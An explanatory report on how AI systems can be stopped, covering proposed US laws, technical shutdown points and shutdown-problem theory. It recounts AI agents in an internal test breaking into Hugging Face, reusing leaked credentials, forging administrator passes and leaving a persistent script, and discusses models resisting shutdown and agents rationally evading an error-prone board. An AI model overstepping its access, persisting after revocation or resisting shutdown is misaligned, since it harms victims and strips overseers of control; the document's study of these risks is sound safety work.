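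Congress has several other proposals before it, which would give the decision to different people.

| Bill | Who could stop a system | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by ordering the company to act | After a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by suspending or restricting a company's AI development | When the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
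| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network an AI agent is using | Whenever it chooses to revoke the agent's access |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The bill would require audits of AI developers and create a senior Commerce Department official who could license independent organisations to assess them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let officials order a halt when a risk is imminent, even if the model is still in development. The AI Kill Switch Act handles these two cases worst. However, "imminent catastrophic risk" is a demanding standard, and a model that quietly rewrites its own permissions might not meet it.

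The two bills also differ on state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. Trahan circulated a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws offering more protection, but she had not published the bill text by 26 November. This dispute could delay both bills, even though it has little to do with stopping an AI system.

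The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, deals with organisations that don't know which agents are running on their networks. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on keeping an up-to-date inventory of agents, verifying who built each one, and revoking its access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The guidance would be voluntary for everyone else.

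That bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell security or internet services that such standards could make more valuable. The standards could still be useful, because an organisation can't stop an agent it hasn't found, and revoking one agent's access does far less damage than shutting down a model that millions of people use.

Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, arguing that humans must stay in control of complex AI systems. A week earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban would avoid the difficulty of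 stopping such a system once it exists, but regulators would have to decide in advance which research leads to one.

In Britain, a proposed amendment on stopping AI would use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security regulation to large data centres. A power under that bill could apply to the data centres where models run, whereas Lieu's bill applies to the companies that offer the models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September calling for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, describes a shutdown switch as his aim. The panel can design one, but companies would not have to install it until the state adopted a rule requiring it.

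### What existing law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include some of the software used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. The article is law, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

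The article mainly covers how to design a system so that its users can stop it. Perez points out that such requirements rarely specify who may order a stop and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. For example, a bank could buy a lending system with a working stop button and still have no employee who is sure they are allowed to press it.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from places including South Korea, the United States, Europe, China and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

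This count gives a short voluntary guideline the same weight as a law covering a whole continent. The finding about what the documents leave out is more informative, because it applies even to the seven binding instruments. Without rules on coordination, a company might stop a model on its own servers while a cloud provider kept running it for other customers. If nobody has to preserve the records, investigators may never learn why the system failed, and if no rule covers restarting, the company may switch it back on.

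Judged by the same three requirements, Lieu's draft is strong on preservation because companies would have to keep both the weights and the activity data. It handles coordination mainly by requiring companies to warn their users. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a company must pass before restarting its system.

Perez would go further on coordination, with a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where it can be halted and an emergency power to order interruption of the infrastructure it runs on, such as cloud services. Under the bill, a cloud company that sold access to a covered model might itself be covered, but one that only rented out computers probably would not be. In that case, an order to the developer might leave other parts of the agent running.

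California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to perform a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

### Whether officials would know enough in time

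The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, and ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Thierer sees little sign of rebellion in the Hugging Face attack and rejects it as grounds for a government mandate. If he is right about the agents, better test design and tighter security would have been more useful than a power to intervene afterwards.

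The attack also gives critics good reason to doubt that officials could act in time. If the bill had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after identifying its agents on 20 July. The department might not have heard until 4 August, about three weeks after the attack ended. Officials would then have had to interpret evidence that OpenAI's own staff had misread for weeks.

Supporters can reply that the company's own ability to stop a system comes first, and a government order is a backstop. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law now guarantees that a company can shut down a system that gets out of control. A company with a working shutdown switch could use it in minutes without waiting for an official. The government's order would matter most when the company understood the danger but didn't want to lose customers by shutting the system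 down.

This addresses the worry about speed better than the worry about what officials know. The department could subpoena documents and inspect a company to verify that it had obeyed an order, but the draft doesn't give officials continuous access to the evidence they would need to make a good decision early. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to that access. The assessors in the FRONTIER Act might supply some of the same knowledge if they reported problems promptly and someone in government could understand the reports.

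### Whether companies would do only the legal minimum

Once a law defines an adequate shutdown capability, a company has less reason to build a better one. It might install a switch that satisfies an inspector but never test it under realistic conditions. The draft allows this because it doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown and gives them 30 days to fix defects.

Bhargava agrees that legislation sometimes sets the minimum standard, but she expects some companies to go further. Some customers already ask their AI suppliers for shutdown features in contracts, because they have little control over software that runs on someone else's computers. Darren Guccione, head of the software company Keeper Security, says in ITPro that a kill switch alone wouldn't make AI secure but would establish an emergency baseline.

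A baseline is useful if many organisations are now below it. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% its researchers had forecast. The survey covers organisations that use agents, most of which the bill would not cover, so it provides little evidence about frontier developers. But it suggests that customers' demand for safety has not been enough to produce tested shutdown switches.

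Perez found that most of the gaps for agents were technical. That also supports this part of the bill, because a duty to build the means to stop a system would address those gaps more directly than a new power to issue orders. Requiring companies to perform a timed shutdown in front of an outside inspector once a year would make the minimum much harder to fake.

### Models the law would not reach

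Charlotte Wilson, of the security company Check Point, points out in ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it to shut it down. Her objection is strongest for models whose weights people have downloaded, because the developer no longer runs those copies and could not stop them if ordered to. A developer that only publishes weights might also fall outside the bill because it offers no hosted service or earns less than $500 million from the model.

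Foreign developers are another difficulty. The department could investigate abroad only where other laws allowed it, and a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a fine. An order that drove customers from a supervised American model to an unsupervised foreign one might move the danger without reducing it.

Not all of the bill's supporters claim that it would solve this problem. Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI in the United States, calls it a step in the right direction and says that superintelligence needs more work. A law that covered only the largest hosted models could still be worth having while those models are the most capable, because they are also the most likely to do something that nobody can contain. It would lose much of its value if models that anyone can download became equally capable.

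Some foreign governments worry that Washington's reach is already too great. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. An order to stop a model entirely would cut off its users in other countries, and the draft bill gives their governments no part in the decision.

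### Costs to innovation and to users

In September, President Trump rejected the AI industry's requests for regulation, writing that strong rules would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Bhargava predicts that the bill will meet opposition because shutdown features are costly and burdensome, and because some existing systems lack them.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers that their competitors cannot. The comparison has a precedent in railroad law. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. But the engineer operated those brakes, while Lieu's bill would also let an official in Washington order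 an AI system stopped, so Beall's argument supports requiring developers to build a shutdown switch better than it supports letting the government use it.

The switch may be inexpensive to build for a model that a company runs on its own service. Anthropic withdrew two such models from all users in June. The greater burden would fall on people who depended on a model when an order arrived. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, warns that losing a model could disrupt their work overnight if officials used the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Guccione thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model. But Barlet thinks clear safeguards could encourage businesses to invest in AI, since uncertainty is often a bigger obstacle than regulation.

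None of this measures the bill's effect on innovation. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but public opinion doesn't measure that effect either. Voters who support the requirement can still disagree about who should be able to trigger a shutdown.

The draft could do more to limit the harm from a bad order. When the department wrote its rules, it would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. When it issued an order, however, the action would only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the *incident*. An official could meet that test without estimating how the shutdown would affect hospitals, banks or anyone else who used the model. Under the earlier stopping rule, that official would be estimating the harm that a stop prevents but ignoring C, the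 harm from stopping needlessly. Congress could correct this by requiring the Secretary to estimate both and to explain why a milder step would not be enough.

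## Technical means of stopping an AI system

An order from a board or a government to stop an AI system works only if someone can carry it out. Stopping an AI agent may take several people in different organisations. One company may run the model, another may run the program that acts on the model's output, and a third may hold the accounts that the program uses.

### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents

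Perez compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways. Any passer-by can stop an escalator, although a sudden halt can injure riders. A chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in sequence. Stopping one train holds up the trains behind it, so railway staff have to coordinate the stop across the network.

Agentic AI is harder to stop than an escalator, a reactor or a train. Several organisations share control of it, so stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. It may also work against the stop, which those machines cannot do.

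A single case can have features of more than one kind. Suppose an AI agent that orders a hospital's supplies is moving the oxygen contract to a cheaper supplier. If someone stops the agent after it cancels the old order but before it places the new one, the hospital may run out of oxygen. As at a chemical plant, the operator needs to complete or reverse the current step before stopping. If the AI company stops the underlying model instead, every other hospital that uses the model loses its agent at the same time, and the problem becomes more like the railway's.

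Many agents now in use cannot undo their actions, as Perez notes, so an operator who stops one partway through a step has to repair the half-finished work by hand. If the agent is merely making errors, she can let it finish the step first. If it may be stealing data, she should cut its access at once, because it could take more with every minute she waits.

### Where operators can stop an AI system

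*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at many levels, from hardware to the software through which an AI system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the system's developer. A switch at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a hardware switch could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

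Most people think of stopping an AI system as cutting off access to the model. The company that hosts a model can block a customer or an internet address within minutes, and can also withdraw the model from everyone. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The withdrawal affected a service with hundreds of millions of users. However, blocking customers does not stop a model that the company uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so they had no customer account to close.

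An operator can also take away the agent's passwords and tools. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and all its permissions, from a soft stop, which removes some permissions or tools. The hospital could cancel its agent's password for the ordering system within a minute without disturbing much else.

Revoking an agent's credentials works only if the operator knows about all of them. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in early July, but within days one of the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The agents later stole the key that an internal system used to sign administrator passes, which let them make new passes. Revoking a pass does little to stop an agent that can make another, so the operator also has to replace the signing key.

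Whoever hosts a model can also stop the serving software, which loads the model and produces its answers. Everyone who uses that copy of the model then loses access to it, unless the host switches them to an older version. Anything an agent has already installed elsewhere will keep running. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents put a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Stopping the model would have stopped the instructions but left the script in place.

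If the model runs on rented computers, the cloud provider can suspend the customer's account. This is useful when the customer can't or won't act, but it also stops everything else the customer runs there, possibly including the monitoring tools that would show whether the stop had worked. It doesn't affect copies hosted by other providers.

Data-centre operators can cut the power or the network connection. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to restricting AI work at this level. But The Indian Express (2026) reports the objection that AI systems run in many data centres around the world, with backups designed to save work during an outage. An operator can shut down a known data centre, but the AI system's work may resume in another.

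A shutdown switch built into the chips would stay with them wherever they were taken. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, give both such switches and chips that report their own location their lowest grade for readiness, which means that not even a working prototype exists. Redesigning chips could take years, and the chips already in use would still lack the switch. Tracking chip shipments is already possible, and authorities need to know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down.

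The table compares these six points. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where someone with the right access is already working on the problem.

| Where to stop it | Who controls it | Likely speed | What else stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company that hosts the model | Minutes | Other work on the blocked accounts | The model inside the company |
| Credentials and tools | Whoever issued the password or runs the tool | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share the password | The model, and any account nobody knew about |
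| Serving software | The company that hosts the model | Minutes | Every customer using that copy | Other copies, and programs the agent has installed |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there | Copies with other providers |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' work in the building | Work that has moved to another site |
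| Chips | Whoever holds the control keys | Unknown | All work on those chips | Chips without the switch |

Barnett and colleagues write mainly about a planned, worldwide halt to dangerous AI work, so their grades are better evidence of what governments could restrict over months than of whether anyone could stop a particular agent immediately.

The best way to stop a particular agent depends on the source of the problem. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials first identify that source, then find the least disruptive switch that would end the incident, find out who controls it and how to reach them, and decide how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need to use several broad switches at once because they don't know which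 narrow one would work.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI had an easier task than most responders would have, because it owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what its staff did after the alert of 19 July.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Staff stop the active tests. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disable 311 storage areas used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created |
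| 20 July | Staff block the ExploitGym test from running at all and at first cut off all outgoing network access for similar research work |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work using the family of research models has stopped, and lock down the models' weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed because it was little used |

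The agents' main activity probably ended within about a day, but finding and stopping every version took ten days. The entries for 23 and 25 July are also hard to reconcile. If all work with these models had stopped by 23 July, little should have remained to stop two days later, so the first report may have been premature. In August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked when OpenAI had "fully" stopped the agent. The answer depends on whether "the agent" means the test, the model or every related version.

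OpenAI's response also shows why the order of steps matters. The agents had been keeping files in an outside storage account, and staff preserved those files before removing them. The files included the Hugging Face passwords that linked the two companies' investigations. If staff had deleted the files without preserving them, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn whom its agents had attacked.

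### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains that automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people paged should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

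OpenAI gave Congress a similar account in a letter to Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar (2026) dates the letter to 31 August and notes that it referred him to the blog post. His office released it on 2 September. Reuters reviewed the letter, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* reports that it described "automated shutdown capabilities" as still in development. OpenAI did not supply the attack logs Casar had asked for.

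In OpenAI's wording of the rule, the 30 minutes begin when staff receive the alert, and staff have to pause the work themselves. CyberScoop misleadingly reported that staff would be alerted within 30 minutes and that work would pause automatically if they did not resolve the problem. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the 30 minutes are the time allowed for checking an alert. OpenAI has not said how long it takes from the first alert until the agent stops.

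The rule's best feature is that uncertainty leads to a pause. If the rule had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff would have had to either show that the alert was false or pause the test.

Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what the agent can do in that time. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of servers, so a pause half an hour after the first break-in would have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI learned what to look for by studying this incident, so the monitors may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

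Other agents could do serious harm in minutes, and railways suggest a way to deal with them. Perez notes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, so regulators limit its speed and the gap between trains instead. The same approach would work for an agent whose possible losses grow steadily:

largest loss = loss per minute × minutes needed to stop it

Suppose a hospital's AI agent can spend $500 a minute, and stopping it takes 40 minutes, 30 to check the alert and 10 to act. The hospital could lose $20,000 in that time. If it can tolerate a loss of only $5,000, it must either stop the agent within 10 minutes or limit its spending to $125 a minute. The spending limit is more dependable because it applies even if nobody answers the pager.

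These methods work only if the monitor is running. OpenAI's monitors were not running during the July tests. The company now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during testing or trial-and-error training. Casar says OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

Fully automatic shutdown would avoid the half-hour delay. Perez gives a good reason to consider it: people lose concentration when they watch for something that rarely happens, and they tend to trust the machine even when it is wrong. He thinks it is sometimes safest to stop the system first and then call a person. Some aircraft controls can already override the pilots.

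When an alarm stops an agent automatically, nobody checks first whether the alarm is false, so every false alarm stops an agent unnecessarily. That may be acceptable in a laboratory test, where the main loss is time. In hospitals, it would be safer to automatically suspend only the agent's ability to place new orders and let a person decide whether to stop its other functions.

### What Perez's incident study found

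OpenAI's agents eventually stopped, but Perez finds that this is unusual among harmful AI systems. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he studied, nobody stopped the system. He started with about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and two language models from rival companies independently classified each one using rules he had set in advance.

When an AI system could have been stopped but wasn't, legal or institutional authority was usually missing, but the October 2026 version of the study shows that this varied greatly with the kind of harm. In cases of false information and economic or social harm, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. In cases involving physical harm or agents, the technical means to intervene were usually missing.

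Stops were also more common when a system was more autonomous. One possible explanation is that a car or robot that hurts someone has an obvious owner who can take it out of service, whereas a deepfake may already be on thousands of websites. The link with autonomy does not necessarily contradict the finding about missing technology, because it is based on every incident, while that finding is based only on incidents in which nobody stopped the system.

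The 80% figure comes from a database of harms that someone noticed and reported, so it is not the probability that a harmful AI system will go unstopped. An agent that an engineer stops in the first minute rarely makes the news, so the true share of unstopped systems could be much lower. It could also be higher for harms that nobody notices.

Using models from two companies reduces the risk that one company's peculiarities shaped the results, but both models may make the same mistakes. The models also had to judge whether a stop that never happened would have been possible, which is difficult even for an expert with all the facts.

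Of the 35 agent cases, 30 lacked the technology. Even with so few cases, a random sample would put the true share lacking it probably between about 70% and 94%, a clear majority. But these cases are not a random sample, and most come from a period when agents were less capable than they are now. I trust the study's finding that different harms need different remedies more than its exact percentages.

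### Copies that nobody can switch off

Every switch described so far has someone in charge of it, but a stolen copy of a model may be running on a computer that the authorities don't know about, and a model whose developer has published the weights may be running on thousands of them.

Developers must apply the measures that are ready for use before a model's weights get out. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous models or giving only selected users access to them, and they think protecting the weights against theft is possible with significant effort. Measures that would still work after the weights get out are much less advanced. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest grade both to building models that run only on particular hardware and to building models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

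Governments could try to control the computers instead. Barnett and colleagues hope any monitoring scheme could leave home computers alone, but accept this might not be possible once dangerous models had spread. Officials would then have to choose between intrusive controls on private property and leaving the copies running. A ban on making new AI chips, another of their proposals, would limit what people could build later but would not stop a model running on a chip someone already owned.

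Even an AI system's owner can lose track of copies of it. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model for several days, although every version was supposed to be under its control. It has now moved the known versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and begun changing the keys that protect them.

Agents that rely on several companies are hard to stop for a different reason. As Goryachev explains, a business that builds an agent on another company's model can disconnect the agent from the business's systems but can't shut down the model. The AI company can stop the model but not the business's program.

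Suppose the hospital's program is set to use a second company's model whenever the first is unavailable. If the first company shuts its model down because the agent is misbehaving, the program switches to the second model, which gets the same instructions and passwords and may continue placing the same orders. In this case the hospital can stop the agent more reliably than either AI company can, because the agent needs the hospital's passwords whichever model it uses.

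Legal orders can leave similar gaps. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Such an order would not by itself stop the model from running outside the EU.

### Testing whether a switch works

Goryachev argues that an organisation that has never tested its shutdown plan only believes the plan will work. He recommends that organisations know who may stop an agent outside office hours, when they last tested the whole procedure, and how many minutes passed between the alert and the stop.

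A useful drill would time each step, because the delays may have different causes. Staff might take five minutes to notice an alert, thirty to check it, an hour to find someone at the cloud provider with authority to act, and one minute to carry out the stop. A faster switch would barely shorten the 96-minute total, but a tested emergency number at the cloud provider might save most of an hour.

It takes many successful drills to show that a switch is reliable. If each drill has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* drills in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A switch with a 26% failure rate would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in twenty, so ten successes don't rule out a rate that high. Ruling out failure rates above 5% by the same standard takes 59 successes, or almost fifteen years of quarterly drills.

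Companies can get more evidence that a shutdown procedure works by testing its parts often and the whole procedure occasionally. A program could revoke a test account's password every night and check that the account no longer works. Full drills could then focus on what nightly tests can't cover, such as whether the right person answers the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. None of these tests would show how a switch performs when a model resists shutdown.

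Perez cites a review of thirty AI agents in which 25 had no published results from their developers' internal safety tests, and most developers publicly revealed almost nothing about how to stop their agents. He also finds that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack doesn't fill this gap. Casar notes that METR and Redwood Research could not examine anything after 13 July, so their work did not cover the shutdown that began on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the response, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI at the end of October to keep its pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed.

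An independent inspector should rely as little as possible on what the company tells her. During a drill, she could try to use the model from accounts the company doesn't know about, ask the cloud provider whether traffic has stopped, and check how much power the chips are drawing. Barnett and colleagues consider regular inspections of data centres feasible now, but they think placing auditors inside AI companies would take more work and that automated auditors are far from ready.

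The inspector could also test for the mistake that OpenAI made in July. With the board's permission, she could start a harmless, little-used copy of a model somewhere in the company's systems without telling the staff who run the drill, and then order a full shutdown. If the staff reported that everything had stopped while her copy was still answering questions, she would know their list of running models was incomplete. She still could not rule out copies held outside the company.

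## Whether the system will let itself be stopped

An AI system or institution might try to prevent its shutdown in a real emergency, which doesn't happen in a drill. An AI system that gains something by running might copy itself to another server before the operator acts, and a foundation might take its board to court.

### The argument that a system would resist

Russell's coffee machine has a reason to disable its off-switch only if four premises hold.

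1. The machine chooses actions by how far it expects them to advance a goal.
2. It expects to achieve more of that goal by running than by stopping.
3. It can recognise that someone may stop it, and it can do something about that.
4. Nothing else that affects its choices, such as the cost of resisting or a trained tendency to obey, outweighs the gain.

Here, words such as "want" and "prefer" describe only what a system reliably does when it has a choice.

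The argument does not apply to designs for which one of its premises is false. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them. The third premise is therefore false for MuZero. The second is false for a system that gives almost no weight to later results, since it loses little by stopping now.

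Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks people pass over the fourth premise too quickly. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise have a goal that favours running and still stop on request, if it gave weight to what people want. An urgent request to stop is also evidence, because the person making it has probably noticed a danger. A system that takes account of harm should therefore expect worse results from continuing.

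Thorstad argues against the claim that it would be hard to build a capable AI system that would stop when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe. To resist in that case, a system would have to care very little about people even after an emphatic warning. His argument does not rule out the smaller risk that a hospital's ordering agent might treat a stop command as one more obstacle to finishing the order. Experiments, including those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), have found that some models ignore or interfere with shutdown requests, but this does not establish how deployed systems behave.

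### The off-switch game

A designer can try to make obedience serve the system's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this works, using a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to produce whatever the human values, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

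Suppose the hospital's agent is considering a new oxygen supplier. It estimates a 90% chance that the change is worth 10 units to the hospital and a 10% chance that it does 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A manager who always judges correctly would allow the change when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore serves its own goal better by leaving the switch alone.

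Real managers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of change it is, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

Deferring is worth more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 6.25, and the agent does better by bypassing her.

Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off-switch. The danger is that a system may wrongly decide that a competent board, like the toddler, should not be able to stop it.

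The risk grows with the system's confidence. In the table, the gain and loss stay the same, and only the agent's estimate of the probability that the action is good changes.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

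An overconfident agent will bypass people it ought to obey. Suppose the manager is wrong 5% of the time and the true chance that the action is good is 90%. Deferring to her is then worth 8.45, compared with 7 for acting. But an agent that puts the chance at 99% calculates 9.7 for acting and about 9.4 for deferring, so it acts without deferring to her.

An agent that is certain of what people want will leave its off switch alone only if it also believes they are perfect judges. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

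Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces less value when it is made more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that this loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game's results also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the hospital's agent could learn the same thing from the purchasing records, it might disable its off switch, read the records and then decide for itself. Assuming that people err at a fixed rate is another simplification. In the game's main model of an imperfect human, she errs mostly when little is at stake, but a real board may do worst in the most serious cases, since those are often the most unusual.

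### What the game means for a board

A board's two kinds of mistake have different effects on the agent's calculation. Let *a* be the chance that the board blocks a good action and *m* the chance that it lets a harmful one through. With the original 90% estimate, deferring is worth

9 − 9*a* − 2*m*

A needless stop therefore weakens the case for deferring more than a missed danger does. With the five-member board described earlier and the same chances of error, deferring is worth about 8.3 if a stop needs three votes, which is more than acting is worth. If one vote is enough, the board blocks 41% of good actions, so deferring is worth only 5.3 and the agent does better by evading the board.

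The board should not become lenient to win the agent's cooperation, because the agent's 90% estimate may be wrong. A better remedy is to reduce the loss from needless stops. Suppose a single vote can only pause the action, and a good action paused by mistake goes ahead later with a loss of 1 unit instead of 10. Deferring to the one-vote board is then worth about 8.6. A quick and fair review after a pause therefore limits the damage from false alarms and gives the system less to gain by resisting.

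These calculations help only with an agent that is trying to produce what people value. For any other agent, the board needs controls that don't depend on the agent's reasoning, such as the power to cancel its passwords.

### Rewarding deference, or removing the incentive to resist

Developers can also directly train a system to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make corrigibility stable. The main difficulty is the Lance Armstrong problem, in which a system that resists only when nobody is watching would earn the same rewards as one that never resists.

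Resistance to shutdown is also hard to define. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that a system may legitimately avoid an early shutdown by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating her. To learn the difference, the system has to learn a good deal about what people want, which developers already find hard to teach.

Utility indifference adjusts the system's goal so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this approach in 2015. Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it finishes its task and 40 if someone stops it now. The designers could add 60 points for being stopped, so that both outcomes score 100.

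A fixed bonus for being stopped soon fails because the agent's prospects change. Suppose being stopped is worth 100 to the agent, including the bonus. If the agent finds a better method and now expects 110 from finishing, it gains 10 by resisting. If its prospects fall to 90, it gains 10 by getting someone to stop it. The designers therefore need a formula that keeps recalculating the bonus so that finishing and being stopped are always worth exactly the same to the agent.

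The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to look after its off-switch, even if the formula works perfectly. If it could save a little money by removing a cable that the switch depended on, it would do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best result in the 2015 work was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

Soares and colleagues wanted more from a corrigible system than indifference to shutdown. As Thorstad summarises their definition, such a system would tolerate or help with correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as the system changes. Indifference does not provide the last two.

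### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition matters because a developer choosing between a safe agent that does nothing and a useful one that resists shutdown may choose the useful one.

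He proves three theorems about why the conditions conflict. Under some mild-looking assumptions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

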